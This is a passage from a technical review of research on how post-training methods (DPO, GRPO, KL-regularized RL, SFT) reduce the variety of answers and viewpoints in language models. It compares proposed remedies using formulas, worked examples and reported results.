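DivPO may have failed in the same table because its gains do not carry over to new kinds of request, or because of how it was implemented. Lanchantin and colleagues trained and tested on the same narrow task, while Samuel and colleagues trained on about 5,500 varied prompts, tested on different ones, and used their own implementation of DivPO. Both papers used Llama 3.1 8B, so the choice of model isn't the reason. Together, the two papers don't provide enough evidence to tell which of the two explanations is right.

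ReDiPO could also lose a minority answer at several points. The assistant is instructed to keep the draft's stance when rewriting, but one author checked 30 samples per model only for whether the topic survived. It did, at least partly, in 93 percent of OLMo's rewrites and 70 percent of Qwen's. A single near-duplicate is also enough to give an answer a low diversity score. If both models gave D 5 percent of the time, D would appear at least twice among the 32 candidates in about half of all cases, and two similar versions of D would then lower each other's scores.

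### Overuse relative to human writing

An answer can be common because it is right, or because most people would give it. DivPO and ReDiPO compare a model only with itself, so they can't tell a common answer from an overused one. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, compare the model with people. They collect 2,000 pieces of creative writing from a model and compute, for each word or short phrase p,

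$$\rho(p)=\frac{f_{\text{LLM}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

where the two frequencies come from the model's text and from human text. For Google's Gemma 3 12B, the ratio was 85,513 for the name Elara and 1,192 for "heart hammered ribs" (the count leaves out small words such as "against"). The phrases with the highest ratios go on a ban list.

A modified sampler then checks the model's output for banned phrases as the model generates it. When one appears, the sampler returns to the phrase's first token, makes that token less likely, and samples again. Each such event also produces a training example that pairs the rejected token with several plausible alternatives. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for example, the rejected token might be the start of "Elara", and the alternatives might include "Nadia" and "Freya". Final token preference optimization (FTPO) trains the model until the alternatives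 score higher than the rejected token by a set margin. It also keeps the scores of all other tokens close to their original values, so the probability taken from the rejected token goes mainly to the alternatives.

Paech and colleagues trained Gemma to avoid a list of 4,000 patterns, once with FTPO and once with DPO, using the same preference pairs. FTPO removed 90 percent of the banned phrases and barely changed the writing score assigned by a judge model, from 67.8 to 67.3. DPO removed 81 percent and lowered the score to 58.2. On an index of vocabulary diversity where the original model scores 100, FTPO scored 98 and DPO scored 82. With 8,000 patterns, FTPO scored 95 and DPO scored 74.

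DPO pushed down the model's overused phrases, and the model's vocabulary became narrower. FTPO avoided most of this narrowing but did not widen the vocabulary. It replaced overused phrases with alternatives that were already plausible under the model, and very unlikely alternatives could not become targets.

Comparing a model with a human baseline is better than comparing it with itself, but a dialect word that is rare in the baseline texts gets a high ratio even if the dialect's speakers use it all the time. Paech and colleagues identify accidental suppression of "legitimate dialects, or minority styles" as a possible harm and recommend that a person review every list before use.

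### Discounting the reward of likely answers

In reinforcement learning, developers can build the penalty into the reward. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, begin with the reason why ordinary rewards favour common answers. In an idealized model of training, the ratio between the probabilities of answers i and j changes at the rate

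$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,a_i-p_j\,a_j$$

where a is an answer's advantage, meaning its reward minus the average reward. Suppose the model gives A, B, C and D 48, 20, 8 and 4 percent of the time and a wrong answer the other 20 percent. Valid answers earn 1 and the wrong one earns 0. The average is 0.8, so every valid answer has an advantage of 0.2. But each advantage is multiplied by the answer's probability, and the push on A is 12 times the push on D. A pulls ahead even though D is just as good.

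Sinha and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that collapse is inevitable. If all the answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model's probabilities don't change. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy keeps equally rewarded answers in their original proportions. The equation does show how a rare valid answer can become rarer while training removes errors, which is a common situation.

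Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by its probability:

$$\tilde r(o)=\frac{r(o)}{p(o)}\qquad\text{with the stable result}\qquad p^*(o)=\frac{r(o)}{\sum_k r(k)}$$

They apply it to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that compares each sampled answer with the average of its group, and they estimate p from the group itself. In the pool of 12, five, two and one, with all four answers valid, the scaled rewards are 1.67 for A, 4 for B, 10 for C and 20 for D, and the average over the 20 samples is 4. Training therefore pushes A down, leaves B alone, and raises C and D. Once each answer has a quarter of the probability, all four rewards are 4 and training no longer favors any of them. In practice, a floor on the estimated probability limits the bonus for very rare answers.

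The tests used problems with a known, finite set of valid solutions, so the researchers could measure exactly what share of them a model found. Inverse scaling's penalty on common answers recovered rare valid ones in these tests. Compared with ordinary GRPO, it raised the share found from 16 to 44 percent for causal graphs that fit some data, from 32 to 90 percent for three-dimensional structures that fit a given view from above, and from 10 to 61 percent for logical rules. In a search for drug-like molecules, it found 7,371 good candidates, compared with 5,695 for GRPO.

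A contested question has no such list of valid answers, so someone has to decide which texts express the same position before counting how common each position is. The bonus also reaches D only when D appears in the group. At a frequency of 5 percent, D would be missing from 44 percent of groups of 16, a group size that worked well in the paper. The end point also differs from distributional pluralism. Equal rewards lead to equal shares, so a view held by one person in a hundred would appear as often as the majority's.

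Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, discount likely answers only if they are correct. Their reward for an answer y is

$$r_{\text{DS}}(y)=\begin{cases}r(y)-\gamma_p\log p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)&\text{if } y \text{ is correct}\\[2pt] r(y)+\gamma_n\log p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)&\text{if } y \text{ is wrong}\end{cases}$$

where γ_p and γ_n set the strength of the two terms. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so the first line gives a bonus that grows as a correct answer becomes less likely. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best outcome makes each correct answer's share proportional to its old share raised to the power 1 − γ_p/β. If γ_p is half of β and all four answers are correct, the power is one half, and shares of 60, 25, 10 and 5 percent become 43, 28, 17 and 12. *Preference* methods can have the same property: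 *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a version of DPO in which the rarer of two equally good answers gains more in proportion.

Gai and colleagues limit the bonus to correct answers because a bonus for all unlikely answers also makes rare mistakes more likely. They tested a general entropy bonus on several tasks and measured the chance of getting at least one correct answer in eight attempts. That chance fell by 9 percent on logic puzzles that averaged 1.5 correct solutions and rose by 3.4 percent on an arithmetic game that averaged 15.7 correct solutions. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) also found that entropy-based methods did not reliably increase variety among correct solutions to mathematics problems.

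Differential smoothing avoided the trade-off. Compared with ordinary GRPO, it raised single-attempt accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points and the chance of success within 64 attempts by 0.5 to 6.7 points. In another comparison, which allowed 8,192 attempts per problem so that very rare solutions could appear, GRPO lowered the share of problems solved by 3.8 points from the starting model's, while differential smoothing raised it by 1.6 points. Ordinary training had made some rare correct solutions harder to find, and the discount prevented this.

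The second line of the formula is worrying for viewpoints because it takes the most reward from the least likely wrong answers. If a rater mistakenly marks D as wrong, D loses more reward than an answer as common as A would for the same mark, so a minority answer depends even more on the rater than in ordinary training. The discount also applies to texts rather than positions, so a rambling, oddly worded defence of A would earn the bonus too, because it is an unlikely text.

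Simply adding a diversity term to the reward can fail. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), the diversity bonus cancelled out in ordinary GRPO with groups of two answers. The distance between two answers is the same for both, so both earn the same bonus, which disappears when each reward is compared with the pair's average. A heavier weight on diversity made the outputs collapse faster. A version that rewarded each set of answers as a whole kept 4.56 distinct answers out of ten.

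### Stepping away from the model's own samples

Neon, a method for image generators, uses self-generated samples without scoring or sorting them. Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk (2025), in *Neon*, start from a trained generator with parameters θ_r. They have it produce a set of images and train it on these briefly, which makes it worse and gives new parameters θ_s. Then they discard the worse model and move the original the opposite way:

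$$\theta_{\text{Neon}}=\theta_r-w(\theta_s-\theta_r)$$

The number w sets the length of the step.

Most generators use settings that favour likely outputs, because those look better, so their samples over-represent what they already do most. Training on these samples moves probability further towards those outputs, and reversing the step moves it back towards outputs that the model under-represents. The proof holds only if training the model on its own samples would push it partly in the direction of its existing error. Alemohammad and colleagues argue that this condition is met when the model is already good and the sampler favours likely outputs. If the sampler favoured unlikely outputs, the reversed step would make the model worse.

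In a text version of the example, each answer is a single token and the sampler squares every probability before rescaling. The samples would then be 83 percent A, 14 percent B, 2 percent C and 1 percent D. If training reproduced those proportions and the step acted directly on the logarithms of the probabilities, reversing the step with w at 0.5 would give 43, 28, 17 and 12 percent. These are the same shares that differential smoothing gave above, but Neon does not check whether answers are correct.

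The image results are consistent with this view. Fréchet inception distance, the standard measure, is lower when generated images match real ones more closely. Neon reduced it from 1.28 to 1.02 for a strong generator trained on ImageNet, with 0.36 percent more computation. On a smaller collection, Alemohammad and colleagues also tracked recall, the share of real images that fall within the generator's range, and precision, the share of generated images that look real. As w grew, recall rose to a peak and then fell, while precision fell throughout. Neon brought no improvement when they replaced the generator's samples with corrupted real photographs, which suggests that the method depends on what the model itself overproduces.

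They chose w by comparing the outputs with real images, so real data still determined how far to go. A developer who wanted to do the same for viewpoints would need a sample of human answers to compare against. Without one, the step could as easily make a rare view more common than it really is as bring it up to its real frequency.

### Whether viewpoints became more varied

These methods diversified stock replies, names, story keywords, phrases, puzzle solutions, molecules and images, but none of the papers that introduced them counts viewpoints. NoveltyBench comes closest to measuring them because its 100 prompts include subjective questions, but Samuel and colleagues' main results combine the scores for these questions with those for requests for facts, random choices and stories.

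*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) found that wording can become more varied while content barely changes. In essay feedback and mathematics problems written by language models, supervised fine-tuning reduced the overlap in wording by 12.6 percent and the similarity of embeddings by 20.6 percent, but the mix of teaching approaches among acceptable outputs hardly changed. The training used no negative examples, but a penalty on words or embeddings could have the same effect.

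*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) lists several tools for counting opinions, including Overton-Bench, which measures how many human viewpoints a model's answers represent. The training study that comes closest to testing this view is *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026). Fu, Son and Bogunovic rewarded a model for covering a list of reference perspectives in one response, and for not repeating the same perspective in different words. This training raised the average coverage score of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 16.6 to 46.7 out of 100. The model without this training scored 27.2 when the prompt asked for several perspectives.

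Fu and colleagues' result is real progress on Overton pluralism but weak evidence for the penalty. The coverage reward supplied the missing perspectives in advance, so the model didn't have to find them by avoiding repetition. A language model wrote these reference perspectives, and people then reviewed them. The penalty also applied only within a single response, so a model that gave one fixed list every time could have gotten the same score.

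*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) describes a more direct way to penalize overuse of a stance. Developers set target proportions for the positions between two opposing poles, a judge model places sampled answers on that scale, and training penalizes departures from the target. In two experiments with a Llama 3 8B model, the mix of stances moved closer to the target. A common stance loses probability only if it exceeds its target share, so the method doesn't treat every common view as overused, but again someone has to supply the right proportions.

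### The cost of a strong penalty

Quality suffered in most of these experiments once the penalty was strong enough. When He and Glass set the threshold too low, replies became long and ungrammatical. They had seen a milder form of this problem earlier and traced it to the end-of-sentence marker. Every negative example contained the marker, so training suppressed it along with the words they wanted to suppress, and they had to cut the penalty on it to a tenth. Training can suppress any feature that common answers share in the same way, including good grammar and relevance.

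DivPO's ρ trades quality against variety, and no setting improved both in the full-story test. The largest value raised the number of distinct words from the original model's 766 to 921 but lowered the quality score from 0.161 to 0.153. Smaller values raised the score above the original model's, but the stories had fewer distinct words. For Antislop, the margin that switches off the push was essential. Without it, FTPO removed 98 percent of the banned phrases, but the writing score fell from 67.8 to 19.6.

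Some of the damage was to safety and ability rather than style. Samuel and colleagues compared ReDiPO with a method that gives more weight to DPO pairs whose chosen answer is unusual. A model trained with that method on human-written stories produced 6.83 distinct answers, compared with 5.88 for ReDiPO on the same prompts. It also complied with 30 percent of harmful requests, up from 4 percent for the original assistant, and its conversation score fell from 7.5 to 5.3 out of 10. ReDiPO kept most of the assistant's abilities, though Llama's accuracy in following precise instructions fell from 74 to 68 percent.

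Reward models or judge models produced the scores for writing and conversation, except for the ratings that He and Glass collected. Part of the measured loss may therefore reflect a bias toward conventional answers, which would lower a minority answer's score however good it was. Such a bias less easily explains ungrammatical replies, missed instructions and compliance with harmful requests.

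## The view that rewards, raters and training data cause the loss

Penalizing a model's own answers has narrowed its output in some experiments and widened it in others, so the penalty may matter less than the rest of the training. Different researchers have proposed three other causes, which nobody has combined into one argument. Raters may prefer familiar text, the training objective may turn small differences in reward into huge differences in probability, and the example answers may come from too few sources. Any of these could make a model lose minority answers even if it was never trained against its own answers.

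### Raters who prefer familiar text

Psychologists have long found that people like things better after repeated exposure and judge easily processed statements to be more truthful. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the people who rate answers for training have the same tendency, which they call typicality bias. They write the resulting reward as

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x)$$

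Here r_true is the answer's real quality, and ε(x) is noise that depends only on the prompt. The base model's probability for a text, p_ref, is a proxy for how familiar the text is. When α is positive, the more predictable of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

The main evidence comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness scores and estimated how well a base model's probabilities predicted which answer had the higher helpfulness score. Their estimate, α, was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other answer in its pair was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated more helpful than an answer one standard deviation less typical. In four other preference datasets,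 the preferred answer was also the more probable one in 54 to 62 percent of pairs.

The four extra datasets are weaker evidence than they seem. Most have no separate correctness scores, so the preferred answers may have been more probable because they were better. In one of them, GPT-4 judged the answers. Even in HelpSteer, two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, so part of the estimated α may reflect a preference for good writing.

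If the bias is real, its effect on training follows from the formula for the best outcome under a KL penalty. Substituting the biased reward gives

$$p^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}\;\,p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$$

Among equally good answers, the change in shares depends only on the power 1 + α/β, which Zhang and colleagues call γ. If γ is 3, each share is cubed and the results are rescaled to total 100 percent, so shares of 60, 25, 10 and 5 percent become about 93, 7, 0.4 and 0.05 percent. The least common answer, D, goes from one answer in 20 to roughly one in 1,900, although no rater thinks it is worse than the others.

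The size of γ in practice is uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, their estimate of 0.57 becomes about 0.003 in the formula. If β is 0.1, γ would then be 1.03, which leaves the four shares almost unchanged. If β is 0.001, γ would be nearly 4. Typicality bias could therefore cause severe narrowing when the penalty is weak or the answers are short, but probably not otherwise.

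The power also applies to individual texts rather than positions, so a position that people express in a hundred different ways loses more of its share than one with a single stock phrasing, even if both start with the same total.

Language models often do the rating instead of people. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that they too favour text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. The paper itself finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes how strongly the model favours predictable writing when it acts as a judge. This is evidence against a feedback loop in which each generation of AI raters is much more conventional than the last.

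### Rare answers that survive in the model

A model that rarely gives an answer may still be able to produce it. Zhang and colleagues looked for such answers with a prompting method called verbalized sampling, in which they ask the model for, say, five answers and a probability for each. They reason that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, but a model asked for a distribution of jokes gives a varied list, because that is the most typical reply to such a request.

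Verbalized sampling involves no training, and in creative writing it raised diversity, measured with sentence embeddings, to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of an ordinary request. For a story beginning "Without a goodbye", three ordinary samples all opened with a woman named Elara who had vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, the stories were about an email from an old friend, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapsed at his turntables. People rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Poems averaged 1.90 with ordinary prompts and 2.39 with verbalized sampling, while jokes averaged 1.83 and 3.01. But asking for a list of jokes without probabilities scored 2.93, so the stated probabilities added little to the diversity of jokes.

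Two of the tests compared outputs with a reference distribution, which comes closer to measuring distributional pluralism. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities, its average probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large pretraining corpus. When models simulated people deciding how much to give to charity, verbalized sampling brought the donations closer to those of real participants.

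Later studies also found that models can describe a distribution of answers better than they can reproduce it in their own answers. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared models with human data on nine tasks, and most general-purpose models were more accurate when they stated the distribution of human responses directly than when researchers estimated it from the models' repeated answers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models that should have chosen evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94 percent of calls. For some prompts, the difference between the model's scores for the options corresponded to odds of over a million to one.

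Small models benefit much less from verbalized sampling. *Sample What You Say* (2026) tested it on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and it reduced the model's sampling error by at most 12 percent. With the published prompt, the model answered 46 of 100 requests with lists in which every probability was zero. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones.

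A capable model may therefore still offer D to a user who knows to ask for a range of answers, while someone who asks the car-free streets question once will almost always get A. This is good for Overton pluralism, but it doesn't identify what made D rare, because a negative gradient could also make D less likely as an answer to a plain question while leaving it available in lists.

### Small reward gaps under a weak penalty

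Biased raters aren't necessary for collapse if the objective itself favours a few answers. For a single prompt, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the probabilities p that maximize

$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_y p(y)=1$$

To enforce the condition, add a multiplier μ times (Σp(y) − 1). At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each p(y) is zero:

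$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\mu=0$$

Since β and μ are the same for every answer, p(y) must be proportional to p_ref(y) times e raised to r(y)/β. Comparing two answers a and b removes the constant:

$$\log\frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(b)}=\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(a)}{p_{\text{ref}}(b)}+\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}$$

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) base their argument in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* on this last equation, which divides the reward gap by β and then exponentiates the result. When β is 0.001, which they describe as a common value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring of two answers that were equally likely at first more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

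In the four-answer example, A starts out 12 times as likely as D. If D scores 0.1 lower, A becomes about 33 times as likely with β at 0.1 and about 264,000 times as likely with β at 0.01. If D instead scores 0.1 higher, it becomes about 1,800 times as likely as A with β at 0.01. The objective concentrates probability on whichever answer scores best, so it can also make a minority view the only one. A reward model's scores for two defensible positions could easily differ by 0.1 for no good reason, and with a weak penalty the model would then almost always give the higher-scoring one.

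When all answers earn equal rewards, training preserves their original proportions, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure too, because they call an outcome diverse only if every high-reward answer gets a high probability. By that standard, the model with shares of 60, 25, 10 and 5 percent has arguably failed before training begins. "Designed to mode collapse" fairly describes the objective when rewards are unequal and the penalty is weak, but with equal rewards the objective only preserves the existing imbalance.

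*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that a KL penalty *prevents* mode collapse, since every answer keeps a probability above zero. Both results are correct, but an answer with a probability of one in 10⁴³ will practically never appear. Sinha and colleagues take a position in between, treating the KL penalty as a way to counteract collapse that developers must tune carefully.

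Researchers also disagree about the direction of the penalty. The common form, reverse KL, averages over the trained model's answers, while forward KL averages over the reference model's. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) and *Beyond Mode Collapse* both link the loss of diversity to reverse KL, which tends to make a model settle on one cluster of good answers. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this happens when a model is too simple to represent several clusters, and that a large language model can represent them. They think the strength of the penalty and the size of the rewards matter more.

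For rare answers, however, the direction of the KL divergence can matter a great deal. Suppose B earns one point more than the other three answers and β is 0.1. Under reverse KL, D falls from 5 percent to about 0.0009 percent. Under the formula that GX-Chen and colleagues derive for forward KL, B has a probability of 93 percent and D about 0.5 percent. B dominates either way, but under forward KL, D would still appear about once in every 200 samples.

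The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes a small, fixed weight (β) on the KL penalty as the modern norm and notes that many recipes for reasoning models have no KL term. Without one, every mixture of the top-scoring answers earns the same expected reward, so the objective no longer determines how often the model gives each answer.

### Cancelling the head start of common answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a change to the reward that they call mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). Answers that score below a threshold τ keep their reward. Among those at or above it, the one most probable under the reference model becomes the anchor, z, and every good answer y receives

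$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(z)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

If all four answers pass the threshold, A is the anchor and D gets a bonus of β times log 12, which exactly offsets A's higher starting probability. At the optimum, each answer has a probability of 25 percent. Their original scores no longer matter, so an answer that barely passes becomes as common as the best one. A fringe view would appear as often as a majority view, as with the inverse scaling of Sinha and colleagues.

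The first experiment rewarded a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for writing either 1 or 2 in the right format. With the ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs ended up giving only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the model had favoured at the start. With MARA, many runs gave both numbers about equally often and still learned the format.

This result undercuts part of the theory that motivated it. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the optimum would have kept them in their original proportions. It never moves a less likely answer ahead of an equally rewarded one, so the runs that ended on 2 cannot have reached it. Something in training, such as chance differences between small batches of samples, must have made those runs end on 2.

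The second experiment used open-ended requests and a reward model, and the gains were smaller. The table shows results on the test prompts, where "distinct answers" is the average number of outputs that differ in function:

| Model | Test reward | Distinct answers | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
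| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard error on the number of distinct answers is about 0.25, so only the forward version shows a meaningful gain. GRPO had barely reduced the number, so MARA had little to restore. In a third test, on drug-like molecules, MARA found 4 to 12 percent more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard algorithm, but no more structurally separate families of them.

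MARA changes only the reward, so samples that score below average still serve as negatives. In the experiment with two numbers, this change was enough to keep both answers, so self-generated negatives did not make collapse unavoidable, at least in that simple setting.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its diversity

Neither biased raters nor a reward can explain losses that occur before either enters the training. Zhang and colleagues also measured the diversity of poems from the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 at successive stages. It fell from 45.4 percent for the base model to 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO. SFT, which has neither preference pairs nor negatives, accounts for about 70 percent of the drop. (With verbalized sampling, diversity stayed near 30 percent throughout.)

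The most detailed study of this kind is by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They compared 13 published versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, from arithmetic and code to summaries, stories and contested topics. Each model wrote 16 answers per prompt. The versions belong to three lines that start from the same base model:

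- Think learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and then went through DPO and reinforcement learning.
- Instruct began as the Think model after SFT. It received another round of SFT on about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources, including several GPT models, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning.
- RL-Zero skipped SFT and DPO, and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

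The main measure was the average distance between sentence embeddings. These are the changes at each stage, as percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks:

| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training, but Think lost nearly all its variety at SFT, while Instruct lost much of its variety at DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to the data. Think learned from two related teachers that write similar solutions, and SFT reproduced that narrow range. DPO then had little variety left to remove, because the chosen and rejected answers already resembled each other. Instruct had more to lose at DPO because it still had more variety after SFT.

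The strongest support for their explanation is that Instruct started from the collapsed Think model, which had 38 percent of the base model's diversity, and SFT on broader data raised this to 62 percent. SFT therefore reduced diversity with one dataset and restored some of it with another. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) similarly concludes that SFT does not inherently tend toward collapse and can bring a model's diversity closer to that of the target answers, whether it starts too low or too high. However, the Olmo datasets also differed in format and content, so the number of sources may not be the only reason for the recovery.

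Much of the lost variety was in meaning rather than wording. The effective number of different answers among the 16 fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, while vocabulary stayed as varied or became more varied. In stories by the Think model, an index of varied phrasing rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Some of the steepest losses were on questions about values. Think lost 78 percent of its diversity on PRISM, a set of prompts about contested topics. It lost 79 percent on TruthfulQA, which Karouzos and colleagues also discuss under values, although its questions concern popular misconceptions and have correct answers. Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier to detect contradictions between pairs of PRISM answers. Think's answers still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, while Instruct's did not. The researchers could not tell whether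 Think was expressing several positions or was merely inconsistent, and they caution that their measures do not show which perspectives disappeared.

Their sampling settings also make rare views hard to detect. At each step, the models could choose only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95 percent of the probability, and a low temperature favoured the most likely of those. If each of the four answers were a single token, D would never have appeared in the samples, before or after training. Unusual longer answers are not always excluded, but the settings still make them less likely to appear.

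Some of the lost diversity was not worth keeping, because a base model makes many different mistakes. For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among all the outputs and then among only the correct ones. The share of the drop that remained among correct answers was 83 percent for following precise instructions and 57 to 64 percent for mathematics. On two programming tests it was 38 percent and less than 10 percent. Answers on contested topics can't be marked correct or incorrect, so nobody knows how much of the 78 percent on PRISM was off-topic or incoherent text.

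They conclude that developers cannot restore diversity solely at inference time, while the model is answering, because Think's answers stayed just as uniform when they suppressed its written reasoning. But suppressing reasoning is only one possible intervention. Verbalized sampling, a prompting method they did not test, recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity in Tülu 3. Their conclusion therefore holds for suppressing the reasoning but probably not for prompting in general.

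### Reinforcement learning and its negatives in the Olmo study

Olmo 3's DPO drew its rejected answers from a small Qwen model, so reinforcement learning is the stage that most clearly uses the model's own answers as negatives. That stage changed average diversity by +4, −5 and −7 points, far less than SFT did. These figures are the best evidence that training a model against its own answers is a minor cause of the loss.

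The RL-Zero results are weaker evidence than they look, because the training may have changed the model too little to reduce its diversity. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 56 percent at the first attempt and the RL-Zero versions solved 49 to 61 percent, compared with 93 percent for Think. Judges preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's about half the time. Training that has so little effect on a model's performance can be expected to have little effect on the variety of its answers.

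Losses on single tasks can also be much larger than the average. When Instruct went through reinforcement learning, its diversity on GSM8K fell by 37 percent of the base model's level, the largest drop at any stage other than SFT. RL-Zero kept 99 percent of its diversity when rewarded for following instructions, but 88 percent when rewarded for working code. Rewards narrow a model more when fewer solutions earn them, and a rater who accepts only one position on car-free streets would presumably have the same effect.

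### Training toward the model's own answers

If narrow targets are the problem, the model's own typical answers should be bad targets. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, tested a method that uses them as targets. The model answers a question several times, and software identifies the correct answers. A copy of the model, the teacher, receives the question and one correct answer. Training then moves the original model's token probabilities toward the teacher's.

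A teacher that has just seen an answer of type A gives higher probabilities to similar answers, and A is the most likely one to be drawn as the demonstration. Nicolicioiu and colleagues show that the optimum is

$$p^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_0(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{1+\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{c}\!\left[\log\frac{p_0(y\mid x,c)}{p_0(y\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where p_0 is the starting model, c the demonstration, and β the strength of an additional KL penalty. The term in square brackets measures how much more likely y becomes once the teacher has seen c. Suppose each demonstration makes its own position ten times as likely, before rescaling, and has no other effect. With demonstrations drawn at the model's own rates and β at 0, the shares become about 79, 15, 4 and 2 percent. D loses more than half its share although every answer was correct. Reinforcement learning with equal rewards has an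 optimum that leaves the shares alone.

Their experiments compared this method with GRPO, which does train against the model's below-average samples. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of science questions, at the first attempt and with 16 attempts:

| Model and method | One attempt | At least one success in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, self-distillation | 72.7 | 78.7 |
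| Olmo 3 7B, GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B, self-distillation | 69.1 | 75.5 |

Self-distillation made a single answer more reliable, but further attempts added less. In a second task, models had to find a path through a network along chains of related words, such as birds or fruits, so the researchers could count the different routes. Models trained with self-distillation found the fewest routes. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), answers from models trained with a similar method generally shared more wording with one another than answers from models trained with GRPO.

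More varied demonstrations did not help. Nicolicioiu and colleagues supplied correct paths from other models at several levels of diversity, and the trained models found few routes in every case. This is a problem for the data explanation, because if it were right, broader examples should produce broader output. The simplified calculation doesn't account for the result either, since in it an even mix of demonstrations would leave the four shares unchanged.

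Self-distillation includes some negative training, since it lowers the probability of tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. But GRPO explicitly penalizes the model's own failures and still kept more variety. In this comparison, then, training the model to imitate its own successes reduced variety more than penalizing its failures did. All the questions had checkable answers, and none was about values.

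### What the negatives may still contribute

DPO and reinforcement learning also use negatives, so the other proposed causes often act through them. When D loses to A because the rater finds it less familiar, DPO treats D as a self-generated negative and makes it less likely. The rater's bias determines which answer loses, and the negative gradient is part of how training acts on the rater's choice. Dropping the negatives would not remove the bias, since training only on the winners would still favour A.

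The argument from the objective leaves more room for negatives to have an effect. The formula for the optimum is the same however the model gets there, so negatives would make no difference if training always reached it. But real training stops early, and the model that had to write 1 or 2 often didn't end up at the optimum. Without a KL penalty, there is no unique optimum. In such cases the individual updates, including those that push answers down, help determine which valid answers the model still gives.

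The best evidence for the data explanation is that large losses occur during SFT, which uses no rejected answers. But DPO then removed 37 percent of the diversity that Instruct still had after SFT, and 48 percent of what remained in the Tülu 3 poems. Tülu's preference pairs included some of the model's own answers, while Olmo's mostly did not. Neither study repeated the DPO stage with the same chosen answers and no rejected ones, so the drop could come from the chosen answers, the raters' preferences or training against the rejected answers.

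## The view that similar outputs do not show lost viewpoints

Most of the losses of diversity described so far are reductions in the distance between sentence embeddings. That distance falls if a model that used to vary its answers about car-free streets settles on one position. It also falls if the model starts setting out all four positions every time, even though no viewpoint has disappeared.

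Some researchers have questioned how similarity between outputs is measured, and others have looked for the missing viewpoints inside longer answers. Together, these criticisms cast doubt on much of the evidence that training narrows the range of viewpoints, but nobody has combined them into an argument about training a model against its own typical answers.

### The Artificial Hivemind

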